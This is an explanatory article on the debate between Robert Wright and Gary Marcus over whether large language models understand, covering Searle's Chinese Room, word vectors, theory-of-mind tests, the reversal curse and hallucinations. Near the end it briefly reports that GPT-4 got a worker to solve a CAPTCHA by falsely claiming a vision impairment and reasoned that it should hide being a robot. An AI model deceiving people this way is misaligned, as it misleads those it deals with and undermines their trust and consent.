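# Robert Wright and Gary Marcus on whether large language models understand

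## Who Wright and Marcus are, and how they came to debate AI

Robert Wright, an American journalist, and Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, disagree about whether large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand anything. Wright thinks they already have some elements of understanding, while Marcus thinks they match patterns in text and have no reliable model of the world the text describes. They debated the question for an hour in February 2024 on Wright's podcast, *Nonzero*, and Wright published an essay explaining his view the same month.

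Both men first encountered the technology behind ChatGPT in the 1980s, Wright as a reporter and Marcus as a student. Each man's opinion of ChatGPT depended a good deal on what he had expected of that technology back then.

### How a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number that sets how much one unit's activity affects the next. Before training, the strengths are random and the output is gibberish.

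Training repeats one small exercise over a very large collection of text. Software feeds the network the start of a passage, such as "She poured the tea into the", and the network outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every next *token*, which may be only part of a word). The software then looks up the word that really came next. The usual measure of the error is −log *p*, using the natural logarithm, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. If the word was "cup", a network that gave it a probability of 1 percent gets an error of about 4.6, and one that gave it 90 percent gets about 0.1. The software then uses calculus to find which direction of small change in each connection's strength would have reduced the error, and adjusts the strength slightly in that direction. After enough text, the network predicts well enough to produce fluent prose. Companies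 then train it further, on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings, to turn it into a chatbot.

Nobody gives the network a dictionary during this process. The network represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training sets those numbers along with everything else. According to Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did more than almost anyone to develop neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". Hinton added that the finished system has plenty of linguistic knowledge that people didn't put there.

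In symbolic AI, the older approach, people instead write down the symbols and the rules. Marcus explained it in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). A symbol is a code that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in most computers. Programs manipulate symbols as algebra does. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program binds y to 12, adds 2 and gets 14. Marcus cares most that the same rule works for any other value of y, including values nobody has tried.

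Marcus used spell-checking to compare the two approaches. The old method was to write rules for the slips people make, such as doubling a letter or swapping two adjacent ones, so that "teh" becomes "the". With enough data, a company can skip the rules and search its logs for people who typed "teh book" and then "the book". But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", and probably no user had typed that before, so the logs alone can't explain the correction. Marcus concluded that anyone would want both methods. He also conceded that purely symbolic systems can be clunky, and that they have done badly at recognising images and speech.

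### Wright, Hinton and the meanings of words

Wright has covered technology on and off for more than forty years, alongside foreign policy, evolution and religion. He wrote *The New Republic*'s 1993 cover story on the internet and *Time*'s cover story on the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, as he recalled in Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview about his latest book. His earlier books include *The Moral Animal*, *Nonzero* and *Why Buddhism Is True*.

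In 1983, while researching an article on artificial intelligence for *The Wilson Quarterly*, Wright telephoned Hinton, who was then little known. The article, published in the Winter 1984 issue, described two schools. The mainstream school took what Wright called the "top-down" approach, in which a machine reasons by manipulating strings of symbols, much as a mathematician puts a problem into notation and works through it. Hinton belonged to the other school and wanted networks of many nodes working at once. He called this "massive parallelism", and Wright remembers how energetically he said it.

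Wright's article described a neural network that had little in common with today's. Each node stood for one sense of one word. "Throw" had one node for hurling a ball and another for hosting a party, and the network was meant to determine which sense a sentence called for. Somebody had to supply the senses beforehand. Wright assumed, as he says most people in the field did, that a machine could use language well only if people somehow explained the meanings of words to it.

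He then followed AI loosely for decades. ChatGPT impressed him when it came out in late 2022, and he told Rozenshtein that he was "blown away" by GPT-4, a stronger model released in 2023. That spring *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google and was warning of the dangers of AI. Wright reread his old article, watched Hinton's 2018 lecture, and decided that his own picture of words and meaning had been "off by 180 degrees", because nobody had needed to supply the meanings. He doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 how far the approach would go.

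Wright thinks the human brain's equipment for representing meaning is very probably a product of natural selection over millions of years. Training produces something that does a comparable job, starting from text that is meaningless to the network. He sees the same thing in vision. The brain has neurons that respond to edges, and neural networks trained to recognise images develop filters that detect edges, though engineers don't specify them. So he prefers to think of training as a combination of evolution and individual learning. In his 2026 book, *The God Test*, he gives this as a reason to expect AI's abilities to keep growing.

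Wright's story of his own surprise is not enough to support an argument about understanding. The fact that nobody supplied the word meanings shows where the vectors came from, but not how much a system can do with them. Marcus had been asking that question about neural networks for about thirty years.

### Marcus, children's verbs and the case for symbols

Marcus entered college in 1986, during the first big revival of neural networks. One of the revival's best-known claims was that a network could make the same mistakes as children who say "goed" instead of "went" without using a rule, just by learning patterns in the verbs it was trained on. The traditional explanation is that children learn a rule (add *-ed* for the past tense) and apply it to a verb that doesn't follow it. Marcus studied these errors for his dissertation and a 1992 monograph on language acquisition, and argued against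 the network account.

Marcus made the point more generally in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). Eliminative connectionism is the view that a science of the mind can drop symbols and speak only of networks of connected nodes. Marcus objected that people apply general rules to things they have never come across. For example, people who are told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", will infer "frum", although neither word means anything.

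An experiment from the same period illustrates this worry. Marcus described it years later to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He trained simple networks of the day, with a single layer between input and output, to copy binary numbers, all of them even. The trained networks could copy some even numbers that were not in the training, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number, and would apply it to odd numbers too. Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolating, or filling in between the examples they were trained on, and poor at extrapolating beyond them. Nearly everything he has since said about LLMs is a version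 of this. He thinks the result carries over to modern networks, though it is fair to question how far it does, since the ones he tested were so small.

Marcus did not oppose neural networks, however. *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001) set out to reconcile the two traditions. He accepted that the brain is a large network of neurons, but didn't think this ruled out symbol manipulation. The book proposed ways to organise neural systems so that they could manipulate symbols, argued that such systems explain language and thought better than networks without symbols, and sketched how they might have evolved. Marcus went on to write popular books on the mind, including *Kluge*, while a professor at New York University. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016.

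By then neural networks had won out within the field, at least in funding and number of researchers. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had dominated AI since 2012. Marcus attacked the idea that more deep learning would be enough in an essay in *Nautilus*, published on 10 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

In his Nautilus essay, Marcus criticised the reliance on scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models improve in a regular way as the models and their training data grow, and many people in the industry took this as a road map. Marcus replied that the models were improving at predicting words, which he denied was a measure of comprehension. He also argued that the regularities were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He pointed to research at DeepMind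 and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, which had already found that size was helping less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His favourite evidence came from GPT-3. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given it a story about someone who absentmindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death.

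His remedy was a hybrid of neural networks and symbols. Much of the world's knowledge is already in symbolic form, he pointed out, so making a machine relearn it all seems wasteful. Symbols are also more dependable for arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and people can inspect them. He cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. He also counted two of deep learning's celebrated successes as hybrids, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

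Marcus observed in an aside in the essay that the vectors inside neural networks "look remarkably like symbols", since each word typically gets its own. This matters to his later argument with Wright, because both can agree that something in the network stands for the word. But Marcus thinks symbol manipulation also requires operations that work on any symbol, familiar or not, and he doubts that networks learn these from examples.

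Much of the field was scornful. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and that Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, had joined in. Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would still "absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Hoffmann that adding data had not solved the core problems and that the big companies were disappointed with their largest training runs.

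The essay's claims about the pace of progress now look wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and by June 2026 Wright could point to AI proofs of theorems that no human who tried had been able to prove, and to AI finding security flaws at a level people had never reached. The essay's case for hybrids is harder to judge. Chatbots now routinely write and run computer code, and running code is symbol manipulation by Marcus's definition, so some of the progress since 2022 may be partly due to the combination he called for.

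### The record of their exchanges

Wright was putting the question to guests before he put it to Marcus. He discussed whether AIs "understand" things with Timothy Nguyen of Google in June 2023, in the episode *How Does AI Work?*

Wright and Marcus recorded their conversation on 13 February 2024. It lasts an hour, and the chapter list in *Does AI Understand Things?* (Wright, 2024) shows how they divided the time. They spent a minute on Marcus's background and seven and a half on whether his views on AI are paradoxical. They then spent ten minutes on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment against machine understanding that Wright considers dead, and seven on whether LLMs have shown "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe or feel. Next they discussed meaning, with five and a half minutes on Wright's notion of a "semantic space" and nine on whether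 anything in an LLM maps onto the real world. These four chapters on understanding took up just over half the hour. The two men spent the next eleven minutes on slowing down AI development and the last eight or so on the state of the field and its possible symbolic future.

A blog post, also titled *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), transcribes a passage from near the end. In it, Marcus complains that nearly all the field's money and graduate students go into the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs run, and says he has never seen a field so "intellectually narrow". He predicts that by 2030 people will say researchers should have tried other things sooner.

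Wright released the episode to the public on 22 February 2024. Judging by the comments on his newsletter page, subscribers heard it a few days earlier. One listener called the conversation tense but civil. Several others sided with Marcus at length, and Wright evidently wrote some of the replies. He told one critic that a fuller argument was coming. That argument was the essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, which attacks the Chinese Room argument and is the fullest statement of his position from that time.

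This is the only known recording of the two together, and as of December 2026 there is no known newsletter reply from Marcus to the essay or social media exchange between them on the subject. A search may also turn up Marcus's April 2008 appearance on Bloggingheads.tv, the discussion site Wright co-founded, but there he discussed *Kluge* with the science writer Carl Zimmer, as Zimmer (2008) noted that day in *The Haphazard Mind*.

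Wright has also discussed the question with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, in *Understanding AI "Understanding"*. In January 2026 he debated it with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna in *The Case Against AI*. Their book, *The AI Con*, is more dismissive of the technology than Marcus is.

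## Wright's argument that language models have elements of understanding

In *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, published on 22 February 2024, Wright argues that John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known philosophical case against machine understanding, fails against LLMs. He also argues that LLMs already have some of the elements of human understanding. He acknowledges that he could be right about Searle and still wrong about LLMs, since a sceptic might come up with a better argument.

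### The Chinese Room

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the thought experiment in 1980. He was responding to AI researchers such as Roger Schank at Yale, who said their programs literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about.

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. People outside slip questions in Chinese under the door. He knows no Chinese and doesn't know that these are questions, but he has a rulebook in English that tells him which shapes to send back for the shapes he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program does only what he does, so it doesn't understand either.

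The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's argument as a short proof by contradiction. Suppose some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Searle could run that program by hand without coming to understand Chinese, so there is no such program. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough.

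Searle's reason was that the symbols in a program have "only a syntax but no semantics". The program has rules for handling symbols according to their shape (syntax), but nothing in it connects the symbols to what they mean (semantics). Searle thought the computer's output seems to be about something only because programmers and users read meaning into it. Wright spends most of his essay attacking the claim that the symbols have no semantics.

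### What Wright means by understanding

Wright says a system has elements of understanding if it processes information with structures "functionally comparable" to those that are critical to understanding in the human brain. The structures can be built differently as long as they do the same job. In the comments under the essay in the NonZero Newsletter, a reader asked how anyone could compare such structures. Wright replied that the essay's main example shows how. The brain must have some way of turning words into a representation of their meaning, and so does an LLM. We can see that the job is the same without knowing how the brain does it.

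The reader also complained that the word "understanding" appears in its own definition. This circularity seems fairly harmless, because Wright is pointing to the human case and asking what else works that way. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which brain structures are critical, so nobody can say how many elements of understanding there are or what share of them an LLM has. Wright admits that much about both brains and LLMs is still unknown.

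Wright deliberately leaves consciousness out of his argument because only the being that has an experience can observe it. If understanding requires experience, we have no way to find out whether an AI understands. He adds that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, although in 2010 Searle recalled having shown that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the original argument doesn't directly support the later wording, but it describes how Searle came to link understanding closely with consciousness.

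The reader wanted to define understanding by behaviour, as the ability to answer well in unfamiliar situations. Wright didn't want to use that definition either, because Searle's premise was that behaviour can't settle the matter, and Wright was trying to refute Searle while accepting that premise. He also pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun agree about what LLMs can do but disagree about whether LLMs understand. So by his own standard, Wright needs evidence about what goes on inside the model.

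### Words as points in a space

His main evidence is the way LLMs represent words. He asks the reader to imagine a graph of animals, with lethality on one axis and speed on the other. He puts the rattlesnake at (8,3), the tiger at (10,10) and the scorpion at (5,2). The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

- rattlesnake to scorpion: √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.2
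- rattlesnake to tiger: √(2² + 7²) = √53, or about 7.3
- tiger to scorpion: √(5² + 8²) = √89, or about 9.4

On this map, the rattlesnake is much closer to the scorpion than to the tiger, regardless of how the words are spelled. A third axis for size would move the tiger further from both. Wright calls the map a "semantic space" and says that an LLM builds a similar one during training, with thousands of dimensions, in which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". People asked what a tiger is would list properties such as stripes, four legs and speed, and Wright thinks a word's vector serves a similar purpose.

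Real vectors are messier than his graph. Nobody labels the axes, and the numbers partly encode grammar. Nathan Labenz explained in *Understanding AI "Understanding"*, a podcast conversation with Wright from later in 2024, that the vectors in a large model typically have between 4,000 and 16,000 numbers. A model deals with far more concepts than that, so most concepts can't have their own axis. The model represents a concept by a combination of many positions in the vector, and each position helps represent many concepts.

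Wright's argument depends on the model using this map to produce its answers. Searle's rulebook, by contrast, goes straight from one string of shapes to another, with no representation of meaning in between. Wright told Labenz that calling LLMs "stochastic parrots", systems that supposedly just repeat likely sequences of words, is wrong for the same reason. A parrot can't paraphrase, because getting from "car" to "automobile" requires something that links the two words by meaning.

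Labenz and Wright also discussed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that supports this better than the distances do. Anthropic's researchers had identified more than ten million patterns of activity, or "features", inside one of its Claude models, including one that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned that feature up, the model kept bringing up the bridge. As Wright retold it, if you asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This shows that the model's representation of the bridge affects what it writes.

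### Apples and cameras

So far the map relates words only to other words. A defender of Searle could say that putting "apple" near "banana" doesn't connect the word with any actual fruit. Philosophers call the missing property intentionality, which means being about something, not intending to do something. Wright says he doesn't know ("Beats me!") whether the word's position, which captures many properties of apples, might be enough for intentionality by itself.

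Wright turns to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. If you point a phone's camera at an apple and ask what it is, such a model can identify it, classify it as a fruit and suggest desserts to make with it. Wright concludes that the model "would know an apple if it met one on the street", and that it therefore has the kind of connection between words and things that Searle said a program could not have. In his conversation with Labenz, he accepted that a text-only model lacks this connection, which for people is part of understanding.

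Searle had considered something similar in 1980, which he called the robot reply. Suppose a ticker tape in the corner of the room prints out digits, and the rulebook tells the man how to use them along with the Chinese characters. The digits come from a video camera, but the man doesn't know that. According to Searle, the camera only gives him more meaningless symbols to process. Wright's essay doesn't discuss this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a possible answer at the time. He argued that a symbol can be about something if the right sort of causal chain links the two, and that a man shuffling papers is the wrong sort. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right sort was. A multimodal model has some causal chain from apples to the word "apple", but Wright goes too far in treating this as enough to settle the question of intentionality.

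Marcus also doubted that LLMs connect words to the world. No transcript of the conversation is available, but according to a listener's comment on the episode page of Wright and Marcus (2024), Marcus repeatedly said that an LLM doesn't know anything about how the world is or operates.

### The schadenfreude test

The two men also disagreed about theory of mind. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had given OpenAI's models a classic test of it, the false-belief task. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what someone who can't see inside will think it contains. Wright reported the results in *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!* in the NonZero Newsletter. The first GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 percent of the tasks, which is typical of a child of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, and one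 from that November solved 90 percent, about the level of a seven-year-old. GPT-4 solved 95 percent in 2023. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged spontaneously because human language is full of descriptions of people with differing beliefs and desires, and a model that could keep track of these would predict text better.

Marcus and Ernest Davis were not convinced. They suggested that the model had trained on articles about these tests and "may have memorized" the answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

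Wright, who was writing a book about cognitive empathy (another name for theory of mind), made up his own test soon after GPT-4 came out. He published the whole exchange as *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"*. In the test, a student answers a question in class, and the teacher remarks sarcastically that there have been worse answers, though none comes to mind. GPT-4 wrote that the student might feel embarrassed or disheartened. Wright asked about the rest of the class, and then about a classmate who is attracted to the embarrassed student's girlfriend. GPT-4 listed five possible reactions. The first was schadenfreude, because the humiliation might lower the boyfriend's standing or make the girlfriend reconsider the relationship. It was followed by opportunism, sympathy, indifference and anxiety. Wright told GPT-4 that he would have stopped after the second.

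Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, simplifies the story in a later retelling, describing "schadenfreude" as the model's one-word answer. The model actually listed five reactions, including both sympathy and indifference, and such a list is hard to get wrong. The most impressive part of its answer is the explanation, which links the humiliation to what the second student wants.

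According to listeners, Marcus saw only pattern matching in the model's answer. One listener understood him to mean that there was no reason to think the answer was more than "another statistical correlation". The listener added that when someone is embarrassed in public, some onlookers usually enjoy it. In 2023, Wright had answered a similar objection from a reader. He doubted that any text on cognitive empathy contained an example exactly like his, and suspected that the model had acquired the ability from text about human interaction in general, including novels.

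That is a reasonable answer to the charge of memorisation, but it doesn't rule out more general pattern matching. Novels are full of people who enjoy a rival's humiliation, and a model could learn that pattern and apply it to a classroom. But people may learn it in much the same way, and one example isn't enough to decide which description is better. The test also has a weakness by Wright's own standard, because it shows only behaviour. He was careful about this in 2023, when he wrote that GPT-4 behaved "as if" it had a representation of another person's mind, and that it might well have one.

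### Objections to the argument

A subscriber who commented at length on both the episode and the essay thought that "semantic space" was only a label. The subscriber argued that the map consists of statistical patterns in people's writing, which reflect their understanding, so a system that reproduces the patterns will seem to understand too. Wright replied that his critics kept talking about statistical patterns and ignoring the internal structures that models build to handle them. The subscriber answered that the structures were nothing more than the patterns, and neither persuaded the other.

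The subscriber is right about where the map comes from, but a representation built from statistics can still represent something. The subscriber also imagined a society that understands mathematics well, except that everyone in it believes and writes that 2 + 2 = 5. An LLM trained on its books would recite the principles of mathematics correctly and still answer "5". The subscriber took this to show that the LLM hasn't learned the principles as people do. But the people in the story also answer "5", and by assumption they understand mathematics. A better test is whether a model can apply what it has learned to cases unlike its training text. The subscriber had a fair complaint here, because Wright's essay hardly discusses the failures Marcus had raised, apart from a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

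Another reader objected that understanding is a kind of experience, and that without experience we might as well say a thermostat "understands" when to turn on the heat. Wright replied that this definition was useless for a debate about AI, though he didn't call it wrong. He said he was claiming only that a system for representing the meanings of words is one element of understanding. (A thermostat has no such system, so his definition excludes it.) The reader conceded that this narrower claim might be correct but found it "pretty ephemeral".

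Some readers also quoted ChatGPT's own statements that it doesn't understand. GPT-4 had told Wright in 2023 that it had no subjective experience, and he had pointed out that a conscious AI would say the same if its training texts led it to. Wright saw around a 50 percent chance that consciousness can exist in something other than a biological brain, though he found it hard to imagine that LLMs were sentient.

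A more serious problem is that Searle could update his room by giving the man the billions of numbers that make up an LLM, along with instructions for turning each Chinese character into a vector and doing the arithmetic. After a very long time, the man would produce a good answer, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. The room would now contain Wright's semantic map on paper, but the man wouldn't understand it. The usual response is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle replied that even if he memorised the rules and did the calculations in his head, making him the whole system, he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

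Wright's essay doesn't address this version, but others had defended systems like LLMs against Searle long before. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle about traditional AI programs, but described the brain as a system that transforms vectors. They thought it was a mistake to conclude that a system doesn't understand because its parts don't, since no single neuron understands English either. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Chang-Eop Kim of Gachon University argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive largely because we picture a fixed rulebook and unrelated symbols, and that a trained network is nothing like that. Kim thinks this weakens the intuition but doesn't prove that LLMs understand.

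Searle would not have been persuaded, because he had considered a machine as brain-like as possible. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged exactly like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and thought it obvious that nothing there understood Chinese. Even a perfect functional match with the brain would not be enough for Searle, whereas Wright's definition makes functional similarity the test. Wright has a good answer to the claim that programs have no semantics if a structure can count as semantic because of what it does. Someone who shares Searle's intuition about the pipes will reject that condition, and no finding about how LLMs work will change their mind.

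The last objection is to Wright's view, repeated in *The God Test*, that the machines in some sense "discovered" meaning. In a critical blog review of the book, finiteape's *The God Test*, a long-time reader of Wright's points out that researchers had planned for this. In 1950 the linguist Martin Joos defined a word element's meaning by the probabilities of its appearing alongside others, and in 1957 Charles Osgood proposed representing meaning with vectors. By the early 2000s researchers were training neural networks to learn such vectors. The reviewer likewise objects to Wright's example of image networks that develop edge detectors as the brain does, since engineers modelled those networks on the visual system.

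Wright has conceded part of this. He told Labenz that the vector format "was built into the machine", and the book says so too, but he stresses that nobody told the network which numbers to use. The reviewer agrees that nobody chose them by hand. The reviewer has the stronger case on the history, and "discovered" is too strong. But the objection doesn't weaken Wright's claim about understanding. If researchers designed the vectors to capture meaning, and they do capture it, then LLMs have the semantics Wright says they have. The objection does more to weaken his argument that training is bound to keep producing abilities nobody planned.

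### Bender, Hanna and *The God Test*

One of the subscribers who sided with Marcus in 2024 urged Wright to talk to Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the 2021 paper that made "stochastic parrots" famous. On 20 January 2026, Wright debated Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on his podcast. According to his published chapter list, about six minutes were on stochastic parrots, Chinese Rooms and semantics, ten on whether LLMs are really black boxes, and only three on whether AIs "understand" things. Much of the rest was about what AI is good for. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wright that June (Rozenshtein and Wright), remembered Wright naming things AI could do and his guests replying that it was useless. Usefulness is a separate question, since a system could be useful without understanding anything.

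Wright keeps the essay's argument in *The God Test*, which came out in June 2026. He told Rozenshtein he liked to think that multimodal models had refuted the Chinese Room argument "once and for all". He told Lichtenberg that to get good at predicting how sentences end, a text predictor has to have some way of representing what words mean. In passages of the book that finiteape quotes, Wright allows that AIs may still lack "true understanding", because anyone is free to add more requirements to the definition. But he expects it to get "harder and harder" to find a definition that excludes AIs.

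Wright has become less cautious about theory of mind. The subtitle of his 2023 post said that ChatGPT was capable of cognitive empathy "to judge by its behavior, at least". In the book excerpt that Fortune published, he says without that qualification that "LLMs have cognitive empathy". The evidence he gives there is still from 2023: Kosinski's scores, the schadenfreude test, and a case in which GPT-4 got a suspicious worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. When researchers prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot. finiteape objects that the text a model produces on request does not reliably explain why it did something.

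## Marcus's counterexamples and how they have fared since 2024

Marcus thinks a system that understands something should be able to handle cases unlike those it was trained on. According to one subscriber's comments in the NonZero Newsletter, he gave Wright many examples of LLMs failing on questions that didn't fit the patterns in their training data.

He explained the idea more fully to the physicist Brian Greene in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation from May 2026 or earlier. He pictured the training examples as a cloud of points. Neural networks do reasonably well on new cases inside the cloud, he said, and start to break down outside it, as his own small networks did in the 1990s.

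A listener objected on the episode page that almost everything is outside the training data, since most sentences have never been written before, and LLMs handle those well enough. The listener thought the useful question was how far outside the data they can go. Marcus's cloud allows for this, because a new sentence can still resemble many old ones. But it is very hard to judge how much resemblance is enough when a model was trained on much of the internet by a company that doesn't publish its data, so the cleanest tests use facts that researchers have made up.

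### Tom Cruise's mother

GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked in a separate chat who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it couldn't answer. Berglund, Tong and colleagues gave this example in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), where they named the problem and ran two experiments on it.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then named each parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded on 33 percent of these questions, even though it had ten tries at each and needed only one right answer. The gap is wider than it looks, because the second set of questions covered only parents GPT-4 had already named. But the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid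 talking about private individuals. Llama-1 models without that kind of extra training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The other experiment used invented people. GPT-4 wrote the facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the researchers gave GPT-3 extra training on 30 rewordings of each one. Some facts always had the name first and some always had the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. These were the results for the largest GPT-3:

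| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

On the reversed questions, GPT-3 assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the set. Changing the model's size, the training settings or the format of the facts made no difference.

Marcus wrote that he wished he had thought of the study himself. He took it as support for his 2001 argument that LLMs have no explicit variables, like the *x* in algebra, so they can't learn that "A is B" can be reversed for any A and B. He noted that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had similarly argued in 1988 that anyone who can think of *a* in relation to *b* should also be able to think of *b* in relation to *a*. He called LLMs "pointillistic masses of blurry memory", meaning that their answers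 depend on the exact wording of the question and on what happened to be in the training text.

The failure disappears, though, if the prompt contains the fact. When GPT-4 is told that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then asked who her son is, it answers correctly. The difference probably comes from how training works. The sentence about Daphne Barrington strengthens the connections that lead from her name to her film, because the network has to predict the film after seeing the name, but never the reverse. When the fact is in the prompt, the network has both names available and only has to pick out the right one. So GPT-4 could make the inference, but training on a fact in one order had not made it available in the other. Marcus accepted that models succeed in this case, but complained that "you shouldn't have to ask it that way".

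Later work supports this explanation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traced the problem to asymmetric weights, in which a strong link from A to B comes with no link from B to A. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. If the model is trained only on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" and then asked who Bob's wife is, it gives Alice the same score as every other wife in the data.

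Ma and colleagues then added sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and proved that *h* becomes greater than 0. Their proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband". In a real model with a billion parameters, adding such sentences raised success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50 percent.

Other remedies change the training more. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which helped a great deal. They argued that more text alone wouldn't, because many facts are rare even in trillions of words. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in. On invented celebrities, one kind of model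 then answered 86 percent of the reversed questions correctly and another answered 45 percent. Both scored 0 when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, because the models then got no practice producing it.

The strongest models of the past year or so have much less trouble with reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing answer. On facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of ordinary questions and 74 percent of reversed ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from nine percentage points to two. No model did clearly worse on reversed questions when the questions were multiple choice, so the models could usually recognise an answer they couldn't produce.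 However, these facts may well appear online in both orders, so this test is easier than the one with invented people.

Several of Wright's readers had suggested something like this in 2024. One guessed that many people who know the name of Tom Cruise's mother would still struggle if asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Marcus had already answered that kind of objection by saying that he wouldn't want a calculator to be worse at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 just because a person would be. That is a reasonable demand of a computer, but it doesn't tell us much about understanding. If people can understand a fact and still fail to recall it from one direction, perhaps an LLM can too.

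The Tom Cruise question is now too famous to be a useful test. Even in February 2024, one of the newsletter's readers found that Google's Gemini could name Cruise if the question mentioned that the son was a famous movie star. Another reader suspected that AI companies patch well-known failures within hours.

### A chicken, a sum, an elephant and a jet

ChatGPT invented a pet chicken called Henrietta for Marcus when Tim Spalding asked it for a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet, according to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings*. Listeners to the conversation with Wright also mention a made-up car crash involving Elon Musk.

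Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, explained such errors with an idea very close to Wright's semantic space. When a model called the actor Harry Shearer British, Marcus wrote that Shearer's name occupies a part of a "multidimensional space" where the words "British actor" often come next, because so many entertainers are British. As for Henrietta, another man called Gary had illustrated a book with that name in the title. Wright takes such a space as evidence of meaning, while Marcus uses it to explain why models say false things. Both could be right, because placing similar things close together helps a model paraphrase but makes it harder to tell apart two people called Gary.

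One listener replied that the prompts hadn't required the text to be true, and that people bluff too. That is fair about Henrietta, since the prompt assumed Marcus had a pet, but a careful biographer would have asked which one. Newer models still have this weakness. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the Wikipedia facts but could not reliably recall 11 to 12 percent of them even after reasoning. Models rarely declined to answer, though they had been told to give only an answer. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85 percent of the stored facts from popular pages and 63 percent of those from obscure pages, as Marcus's account would predict.

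Listeners disagree about the arithmetic example. One remembered it as adding ten-digit numbers. Another said that Marcus's post was about multiplying two five-digit numbers, and that ChatGPT could add ten-digit numbers perfectly well. In either case, Marcus's point was that long sums use the same steps as short ones, so a system that understood the method it was reciting should manage both. The models failed on long sums, which are less common in the training text.

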